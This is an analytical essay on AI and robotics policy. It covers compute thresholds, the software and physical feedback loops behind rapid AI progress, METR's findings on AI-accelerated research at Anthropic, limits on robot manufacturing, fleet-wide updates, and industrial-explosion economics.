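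Training compute does not depend on how many machines run a model, or on what those machines can lift, drive or break. Copying π0.5 into a million humanoids would not change its training compute, and neither would giving one company the power to command them all. Product safety rules deal with a robot that crushes somebody's hand, but they may not deal with a fault or hostile update that affects a million robots at once, so the exemption leaves a gap for that kind of risk.

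Some robot models may cross the threshold anyway. Epoch AI's trend line implies that the training compute of leading robot models grew about 4.5 times a year between 2018 and 2025. At that rate, a successor to the largest model in the table would have reached 10<sup>25</sup> around autumn 2026. By Epoch AI's way of counting, a robot company could also cross the threshold without changing its factory or robots, by starting from a bigger general model that another company had trained.

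Frontier models are growing about as fast as robot models, so legislators may raise the thresholds. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that around 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator with a small staff would want to examine only the largest of these, and raising the thresholds would leave robot models even further below them.

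EU rules already partly cover robots with frontier planners, because the planner is far above the EU's compute threshold. But the developer may have tested the planner mostly as a chatbot or coding tool. Somebody would still need to test it in a robot, much as the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed would require.

Adding a second trigger, based on how many machines run the same model or take updates from the same source, would close the gap more precisely than lowering the compute threshold. Ten laboratory robots running π0.5 would stay exempt, but a national fleet of a million robots running the same model would not.

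## Whether general capability could jump under each strategy

A threshold based on training compute or the number of machines works only if regulators have time to revise it as AI improves. The third premise of the reassuring argument is that they will have time, because AI in robots improves gradually. Frontier models might improve suddenly. A developer that made several years of progress in a few months could end up with a system far beyond what its safety tests can handle.

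### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures suddenness by extending a past trend and working out how many years early a new result arrived. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Five years ago a technology stood at 600 units and was gaining 2 units a year, and it has now reached 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the result came

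200 / 2 − 5 = 95 years early

AI Impacts calls this a *discontinuity*, "moderate" if it amounts to between 10 and 100 years of progress and "large" from 100 years upwards.

AI Impacts studied 38 trends, mostly ones that looked likely to contain a jump, and found at least one jump of this size in 20 of them. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive. In AI, however, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, whose success at labelling images in 2012 helped start the current AI boom, was not a ten-year jump either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rates the default chance of a jump as quite low. It finds the arguments that AGI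 would be an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so.

Growth can also be very fast without a jump. Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold a year, but extending the same trend would have predicted it, so it would count as zero years early. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive before AI that could make it grow by 100%. Such progress would be continuous, but a government used to 3% growth would have great difficulty managing it.

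Ten years is a high threshold for AI, where much smaller jumps could matter. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a gain that came just over six months early by the AI Impacts measure. METR's time horizons can more than triple in six months. Extra compute may explain part of Mythos's gain, because the model was reportedly larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. If so, progress in later models might slow towards the old pace.

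### The software feedback loop

If AI does more of the research that improves AI, progress could speed up without many new chips. Better models would do research faster, and the research would produce still better models. This is the *software feedback loop*, which people at frontier laboratories usually call recursive self-improvement.

It doesn't necessarily accelerate. New ideas get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, so the question is whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. *Software efficiency* is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its speed is proportional to software efficiency. The loop then accelerates if

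r > 1

In other words, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency. Suppose the first doubling of research takes six months:

| r | Gain in software efficiency per doubling of research | Time taken by the first three doublings of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4-fold | 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months |
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 months, 6 months, 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 6 months, 8.5 months, 12 months |

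Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much research as the one before. When r is 2, each doubling makes AI four times as fast, so the next takes half as long. When r is 0.5, each doubling makes AI only about 1.4 times as fast, so the next takes about 1.4 times as long.

With r at 2, the times would add up to only 12 months, after which progress in the model becomes infinite. Chip shortages or limits on software efficiency would stop it well before then. Until that point progress would be smooth, with each month's gains following from the last, but it could be so fast that an inspector who visited once a year would find several years' worth of progress each time.

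*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. More capable models give a developer more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Chips matter most in the second link, because AI researchers need them to test their ideas.

Experiments use a lot of computing power. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of that paid for the final training of the models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share spent on final training was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. If a laboratory added a million AI researchers but no chips, many of their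 experiments would therefore have to wait. Better researchers could waste fewer experiments, but some methods can only be shown to work in very large training runs, and a laboratory can't do many of those.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tracked progress with an internal index that combines many tests. According to ifeng Tech's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes Tune* (2026), the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

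By the AI Impacts measure, a year at the new pace puts Anthropic's models about 11 months ahead of the old trend. That lead built up gradually over the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could instead fit a single step up at Mythos with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

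It is less certain how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Different ways of analysing the tests give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models.

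A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is helping individual researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Training compute also contributes to progress and hasn't sped up, so improvements in software must be arriving two to three times as fast. Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up:

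2<sup>2</sup> = 4 to 3<sup>2</sup> = 9

So AI must be multiplying researchers' work by four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. This similar figure gives the calculation some support, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The speed-up may not reach every part of research. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Choosing a new research direction is harder to train for, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's November tests fit this pattern. Newsroom America reported that models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at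 scoring philosophical arguments.

The Anthropic evidence therefore suggests that the software loop has started, at least at one company, but it doesn't show whether r is above 1. Davidson thinks the doubled pace rules out the view that a fixed supply of chips prevents any large speed-up. A lack of chips could still slow progress later, and Davidson says the matter "still could go either way". Without runaway acceleration, Davidson still expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that people could handle even that.

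Forecasters disagree about how soon full automation will come. The AI Futures Project now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast is based largely on METR's estimate, so any error there would carry over. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually everything.

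The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil is much more cautious, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Yet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Neither thought the difference was very large. Even if the cautious forecast is roughly right, a general-model strategy carries a substantial risk of extremely rapid progress within a few years.

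### The physical feedback loop

Many Chinese scientists expect AI to improve itself in a different way, by learning from the physical world. Qian pieces this *physical feedback loop* together from their speeches, interviews and papers. For a robot that packs glasses, one cycle might go like this:

1. A multimodal model takes in camera images and an instruction, and recognises the glasses and the box.
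2. A *world model*, which predicts how the world will respond to an action, works out what would happen if the robot gripped a glass by its rim.
3. The robot tries the grip that the world model favours.
4. The glass slips. Cameras and sensors record how the result differed from the prediction.
5. Developers, or eventually the system itself, use the recording to retrain the models, and the robot tries again.

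Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, has described the whole loop. He was about to take the company public at the time, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. But Qian finds similar designs among company founders, academics and scientists close to the state, which suggests that this is more than coordinated marketing.

The usual argument for the loop is that AI will eventually learn all it can from text. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, argues that a fixed collection of data can't contain more than people have already expressed, whereas a machine acting in the world can keep gathering new information. He believes enough cycles of this loop would take AI beyond human intelligence. Zhang Bo, who pioneered research on embodied AI at Tsinghua University in the 1980s, thinks real intelligence requires a body. On this view, AI first learns by talking with people, then by acting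 in virtual worlds, and finally by acting in the physical world.

Some official bodies also treat embodiment as a path to AGI. *China's Embodied AI*, a CSET report (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), found that a 2024 guide from China's National Library of Standards grades embodied AI in stages, the last of which is AGI. Attendees at a 2025 national conference in Beijing concluded that embodiment was an important technical path to AGI. A month later, Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

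Support for focusing on robots is far from unanimous. Qian found no clear interest in robots at DeepSeek, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers embodiment crucial but still expects large models to remain the foundation for later AI.

Other influential people care mainly about deployment. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, thinks that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand story of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, wants AI to solve practical development problems. Qian thinks this focus is probably closer to the government's own reason for funding robots, which is China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce. Scientists who want self-improving robots can still apply for the same funding by describing their work as useful to industry.

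Agreement among Chinese researchers is only weak evidence that general intelligence needs a body. Their companies are short of chips and strong in manufacturing, which gives them an incentive to favour a theory that makes factories more important. Qian makes the same point about Americans, who have plenty of chips and believe in software. Frontier models' recent success at controlling robots also counts somewhat against the theory, although these models still do badly at precise work, where physical experience probably helps most.

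Hannas and colleagues, who take China's programme very seriously, acknowledge that embodiment won't automatically lead to AGI and that the research might just produce better robots. A robot that has packed a million glasses could be very good at packing but no better at chemistry or programming. In that case, the physical loop would improve manual skill with little effect on general capability, and it would not create most of the catastrophic risk discussed for frontier models.

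### Why the length of a cycle matters

Small gains accumulate much faster in a loop with short cycles. Suppose that every cycle improves AI by 10%, that a software cycle takes two weeks and that a robot cycle takes six months. Over two years, the software loop completes 52 cycles and the robot loop four:

1.1<sup>52</sup> ≈ 142

1.1<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.5

The software becomes about 142 times as good, and the robots about 1.5 times as good. To keep up, the robots would have to become about 3.5 times as good each cycle instead of 10% better.

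These numbers are invented, and the comparison is very sensitive to them. A two-week cycle may be realistic for a small experiment, but a frontier developer needs longer to train and release a model. OpenAI took about two months to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. At 10% per release, twelve such cycles would give only about 3.1-fold growth. But developers can accumulate many software improvements between releases, so the loop is probably faster than the release schedule.

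A fleet of robots can also shorten the physical cycle by learning in parallel. Hannas and colleagues describe a car factory where mobile robots would share everything they learn with each other and with a central AI system. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day could match Generalist's 270,000 hours of training data in two weeks.

But more robots speed up only the data-gathering part of the cycle. Suppose a six-month cycle consists of four months of gathering data and two months of retraining, testing and installing the new software. Ten times as many robots could gather the same data in 12 days, which would cut the cycle to about 2.4 months. A hundred times as many would cut it only to about two months.

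| Assumed cycle | Cycles in two years | Growth at 10% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Software experiments, two weeks | 52 | 142-fold |
| Frontier model releases, two months | 12 | 3.1-fold |
| Robots, six months | 4 | 1.5-fold |
| Ten times as many robots, 2.4 months | 10 | 2.6-fold |
| Robots trained almost entirely in simulation, two weeks | 52 | 142-fold |

A bigger fleet might instead gather data for the full six months and make a larger gain in each cycle. Whether it does depends on how varied the data is. Lin and colleagues measured steep improvements from adding new objects and environments, and a thousand robots plugging the same connector into the same battery would provide little of either. China's duplicated training grounds show how a country can have many robots without getting much variety in its data.

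Simulation could help more than extra robots, because a simulated robot can practise faster than real time and fall without damaging anything. Hannas and colleagues report that a state-backed robotics centre in Shanghai has a simulation platform that can train 100 kinds of robot with a single codebase. If developers could do nearly all the training in simulation, the training cycle might shrink from months to weeks. However, a robot trained on a poor simulation of friction would still drop objects, and it is hard to tell how well Chinese developers transfer skills from simulation to real machines.

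Simulation also needs concentrated computing power. If a developer moves its robots' learning into a simulator, that learning happens in a data centre, where adding chips allows more practice. The physical loop then becomes much like the software loop, so a government that funded robots in the hope of avoiding rapid, compute-driven progress could still get it.

A robot loop that stays in the physical world is considerably less likely to produce a sudden jump in general capability. In the illustrative figures, it grows much more slowly than the two-week software loop even with ten times as many robots, and its gains may not spread beyond manual work. It could still accelerate if better robots attracted more buyers, who then provided more data, but the rate at which factories could build robots would limit it. A new frontier model could improve the robots much more suddenly, but that jump would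 come from the general-model strategy, possibly in another country.

### Laboratories that don't call it a race

A robotics strategy also doesn't stop a country's AI developers from starting their own software loop. Qian found that some Chinese laboratories were already automating their research without calling it recursive self-improvement or a race to AGI.

In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the recordings back into training. The institute called it a "self-evolving closed loop" and reported that it had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, and the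 institute presented its work partly as a contribution to the government's AI adoption targets.

Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. A company that only wants to sell chatbots or factory software still saves money by automating its programmers' work, and the same tools can help it build better models. Government plans that emphasise deployment therefore don't reliably show whether AI has begun helping to build better AI.

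The two examples don't show that it was already accelerating. Writing code is only part of AI research, so a company could automate most of its coding without progressing much faster overall. Discovering 100 architectures is impressive only if some of them work better than existing ones at large scale, and testing that takes chips. MiniMax spent about $141 million on computing for research and development in a recent 12-month period, less than 3% of what OpenAI spent on it in 2024.

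The chip shortage may slow a Chinese software loop more than the government's preference for robots does. The shortage won't necessarily keep China far behind, because a company that learns from others can skip many of the experiments a leader has to run. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which can be used to train another model to copy Claude's abilities. They found only mixed evidence that followers spend less on experiments, because MiniMax fit the pattern but Z.ai did not.

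Qian recommends that foreign governments judge how fast China could move by tracking its capabilities rather than its mentions of AGI. Useful signs would include how much computing power Chinese laboratories give to AI agents running experiments, and whether the laboratories' models are improving faster than their chip supply would explain. The same signs would matter in Japan or South Korea, where a company with a government contract for robot software could automate its research for purely commercial reasons.

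## How fast robots can be built, upgraded and put to building more robots

A developer that has trained a better model can run huge numbers of copies almost immediately. The number of robots grows much more slowly, because manufacturers have to build each one from motors, gears and sensors. This gives some support to the premise that a strategy of embedding AI in products brings gradual change. But manufacturing limits only the number of robots, and existing robots can get better software overnight.

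### What factories make now

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production had been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
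| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend in humanoid shipments is a poor guide to the future because it started from almost nothing and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Companies shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, but more than 60% were still for entertainment, research or producing training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing.

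Even the number of humanoids is uncertain. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reported that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months but didn't disclose its method. Company filings are more reliable. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and recorded sales of 5,215.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly production could increase if humanoids became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as they could get. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion.

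The first step is to build new factories, which a Chinese company can do in 6 to 9 months if it hurries, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company there could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. That is a big investment, but the world's car industry could easily afford it.

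The parts are a tighter limit. The world already makes far more cameras, batteries and bearings than robot makers could use. High-precision *reducers* are much scarcer. These are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four of a type called cycloidal. World production is about 3 million and 2 million a year, so either type would run out at the same point:

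3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer, so the real limit is lower. More dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (the motors and gears that move a joint) in each hand. If other makers followed that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could at least quadruple by 2030 on current expansion plans, and grow 10 to 30 times if demand soared.

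If demand soared at the end of 2027, one group of forecasters thinks factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Their separate calculation, based on wartime production of tanks and aircraft and other sudden surges in demand, gave 10 to 30 million, but it didn't check whether there would be enough gears. Without a surge in demand for humanoids, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030.

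A much higher figure comes from Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* Carmakers turn out about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in all. If they switched to 80-kilogram robots and were half as efficient by weight, they could make

(135 billion × 0.5) / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd thinks this might take less than five years, but acknowledges that some part could run short or that the expansion could take much longer. Reducers are an obvious candidate for a shortage. At six per robot, that many humanoids would need about 1,700 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. Denain and Rivière's range is therefore a much better guide to 2030, at least while people run the expansion.

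### One update for a whole fleet

Japan wants 10 million robots of all kinds by 2040. If they were all humanoids, and factories could make only 500,000 a year, building them would take

10,000,000 / 500,000 = 20 years

One software update could then change what all 10 million can do. The largest AI model commonly run on board a robot has about 14 billion parameters and takes up about 28 gigabytes. A robot could download that in under 40 minutes over a wireless link of 100 megabits a second. A careful manufacturer would try the update on a few robots first and then update the others over several weeks, but that is still far less than 20 years.

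Slow growth in a robot fleet could therefore mislead a government. It might watch the number of box-carrying robots rise predictably for years and write its rules for machines that carry boxes. If a new model then enabled the same robots to wire electrical equipment and repair other robots, their new abilities would not be delayed by years of construction, because the fleet would already exist. The upgrade could come from a frontier model developed by a foreign laboratory.

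How much a software update can add depends on whether software or hardware limits the robot. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but could neither see nor think. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery. Remote control can therefore test whether hardware is the limit. If a skilled person can do a job by operating a robot remotely, the robot's hardware is good enough for that job and only the software is missing.

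Many robots would fail this test for most jobs. A delivery robot without arms can't learn to wire anything. A welding arm bolted to the floor may have no camera, and technicians would have to visit each arm to fit one. Robots also wear out, and Todd assumes that a humanoid working around the clock lasts three years. If so, a fleet built at 500,000 a year would never exceed 1.5 million, and keeping 10 million in service would take production of about 3.3 million a year. So a very large fleet can't be built up slowly unless the robots work shorter hours and last longer. But a fleet replaced that often would also have fairly recent chips and cameras, which would make an update more effective.

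A frontier model is far too big for the chips inside the robots, so the robots would have to reach it over a network, with enough data-centre chips to serve them all. In tests by Chiam and colleagues, seven robots could share one large Nvidia chip. At that rate, 10 million robots working at once would need about 1.4 million of these chips, more than twice the number of processors in Colossus 2. The true figure could be well above or below this, because a frontier planner would not need to reply as often as the robot model in those tests but is also much larger. Either way, upgrading the whole fleet to a frontier model would be quick only if the data centres already existed.

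Certification could deliberately slow upgrades. If the law required a new safety test whenever a robot's model changed, as Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents, the manufacturer would have to wait for the result. This would slow manufacturers that obeyed the law, but not a government that exempted its own robots in a crisis.

Having several manufacturers also makes it less likely that every robot changes at once, but a few companies ship most of the robots. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 44% of Counterpoint Research's total. The five largest makers, including AgiBot, shipped 86% and could have updated all of those robots. If several makers licensed the same AI model to control their robots, one developer's improvement could reach most of the fleet after each company had adapted it to its own machines.

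A sudden upgrade is therefore most plausible for recent robots of similar design that have cameras, reasonably good hands and a network connection. Few of today's factory arms fit that description, but the humanoids China is subsidising increasingly do.

### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility that robots will help to make more robots, because it would matter only after many capable ones were at work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, examines what could happen then. An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth of physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages:

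1. AI directs human workers. A mechanic wears a camera and a headset, and an AI system explains each step of an unfamiliar repair. Better instructions, better-run companies and former office workers moving into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers. No single robot copies itself, but a network of mines, factories and machines can make every part of another such network without human labour.
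3. Very small machines do the building. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do, so engineers would keep shrinking the machines until they reached nanotechnology, which builds structures on an atomic scale.

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that at the start of the second stage, with today's physical technology but plentiful AI to direct the work, the stock would double in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways.

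One estimate starts with American manufacturers, which each year add value equal to about half of their physical capital. If they invested all of that value in new factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think expert AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

The other is to ask how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might do six times as much, because it works day and night and has expert direction. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in

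100,000 / (40,000 × 6) ≈ 0.42 years

or about five months. But a price of $100,000 covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, and rapid growth would mean building whole new factories in a hurry. Allowing for this gives one to two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management then brings the estimate back to about a year.

Both calculations are rough, and Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the second. Their appendix concludes, more cautiously, that the first doublings would probably take a few years, rather than months or decades. Even at that pace, the number of robots would grow faster than it has recently.

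Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. If it takes three, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The robot population would be 512 times as large after five years and three months. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, but their evidence is that fruit flies and rats reproduce that fast, which is a weak guide to how fast factories could make robots.

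Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has made rapid progress in mental work, because research and programming cover a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leave far more written records to learn from, and happen entirely on computers. They also expect it to be slower than progress in AI software. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, whereas they guess that robot technology takes one to four years. Millions of copies of a newly trained model can start work, while the first million perfect humanoids would take years to make.

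If this order is right, a country that concentrates on robots can't start the full explosion by itself, because it needs AI good enough to run the factories. That AI is more likely to come from a strategy focused on general models.

### An economy that makes its own workers

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated the doubling time from much more detailed data. Binder assumed that AI can do human mental work at a competitive cost and that there is no other new technology. The estimate uses the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steelmakers buy ore and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry needs.

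Binder models an economy in which robots and computer chips replace the workers in every industry, and in which the economy must also produce those robots and chips. Binder then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything. At that maximum rate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build factories.

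The price of robots makes little difference to the speed of growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. In a longer version of the calculation, Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), the doubling time rises to just over two years if robot bodies are ten times as expensive and the AI needs ten times as much computing power. Most of the economy's effort goes into metals, machinery and construction, so expensive robots add only a modest amount to the total. Better production methods would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 3*.

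The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, which is broadly compatible with Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 10 million a year.

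Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why automation would have such a large effect. In the simplest case they consider, machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. Today, extra machines are of limited use without people to operate them. In this equation they are useful by themselves, so the economy can grow simply by making more. If A is the number of new machines that one machine can make in a year, s is the share of output that goes into making machines, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year, then machines grow at the rate

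sA − d

As an illustration, let each machine be able to make one more a year, and let 10% wear out:

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate of machines per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 40% | 21 months |
| 100% | 90% | 9 months |

The share of output that people reinvest therefore matters about as much as the technology. Binder estimates that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which is close to the top row. He expects much higher reinvestment once machines no longer need workers, and calculates a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half. A government preparing for war might reinvest nearly everything, while voters who wanted better houses and longer holidays might choose much slower growth.

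All these results depend on full or nearly full automation of physical production. Binder acknowledges that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but argues that their forecasts imply full automation won't happen. Trammell and Korinek don't estimate how likely it is. Full or nearly full automation remains a large assumption, because robots still fail to load a dishwasher.

### Energy, materials, chips and regulation

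Binder expects oil to run short once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning that much would severely damage the climate. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels at today's costs, with a doubling time closer to two years than one. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use, according to Trammell and Korinek.

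Minerals would get more expensive as miners moved to poorer deposits. Binder calculates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings. But mining is only about 1% of output, so this would hardly change the growth rate.

Trammell and Korinek's model suggests a stronger effect in the long run. They add a resource that nobody can make more of, which they call land. Once machines can replace workers, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of the economy. If technology improves by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, the economy grows by

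1% / 0.05 = 20% a year

The same technological progress gives growth of only about 1.5% a year when the economy also depends on human labour. Growth of 20% a year would be extraordinary, but the economy would still take about three and a half years to double, not one. If technology stopped improving, growth in this version would eventually stop too. Binder's calculation needs no new technology because it concerns the first several doublings, when land and ore are still plentiful. Those doublings are enough to upset the balance of power between countries, so long-run scarcity only partly answers Binder's argument.

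Advanced chips could run short much sooner. In the online discussion of Binder's series, one reader expected the main obstacle to be expanding production of the most advanced chips. Binder thought this unlikely, because chips are a small part of the physical capital required, but said he hadn't investigated it in detail. The objection is serious, because a part that accounts for a tiny fraction of an economy's costs can still delay everything else if only a few factories in the world can make it.

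The same reasoning applies to human labour. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. If robots did everything in a factory except repair the wiring, the number of electricians would limit production. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. Moving people between jobs works better if the remaining tasks are easy to learn than if they require ten years of training.

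Binder thinks governments could slow the explosion through regulation but would find it very hard to prevent. Companies would move from strict countries to permissive ones, and a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that didn't. But even a slowdown of a few years would matter a great deal for which country gets there first, or for whether people have time to prepare. A factory is also easier to inspect than a computer program, so a treaty limiting robot production might be easier to enforce than one limiting research.

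### Losing the race for models and winning the one for factories

A country with many robots, engineers and parts suppliers could start an industrial explosion sooner than a country with better AI models that had to build its factories first. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still achieve *industrial dominance*, which means producing so much more than everyone else that they have decisive power.

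China is the obvious candidate. It has more than half of the world's industrial robots and accounted for over 80% of humanoid installations in 2025, according to TIME's *China dominates the physical AI race*. It can build factories in less than half the time most Western countries need, and its reducer makers are in the same industrial districts as their customers. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. He expects this to bring military power too, since automated factories could make shells and drones without workers, and the country would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

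It also seems easier to catch up in AI than in factories. A spy can copy a model in hours, and a rival can train its own model on the original's answers, but a country can get a thousand factories only by building or conquering them. Even without theft, the country with the best AI may want to sell it abroad. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson gives the example of American AI systems instructing German workers in German factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen elsewhere, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. The new robots would then be in other countries, whose governments could tax them.

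But better AI might also make factories multiply faster. Suppose country B has better AI, but country A starts with four times as many robots and factories and doubles them every year.

| Country B's doubling time | When B catches up with A |
|---|---|
| 12 months | Never |
| 9 months | After 6 years |
| 6 months | After 2 years |

If B doubles every six months but A gets equally good AI after one year, A still has a twofold lead and keeps it. The value of A's factories therefore depends on how much better B's AI is, and for how long.

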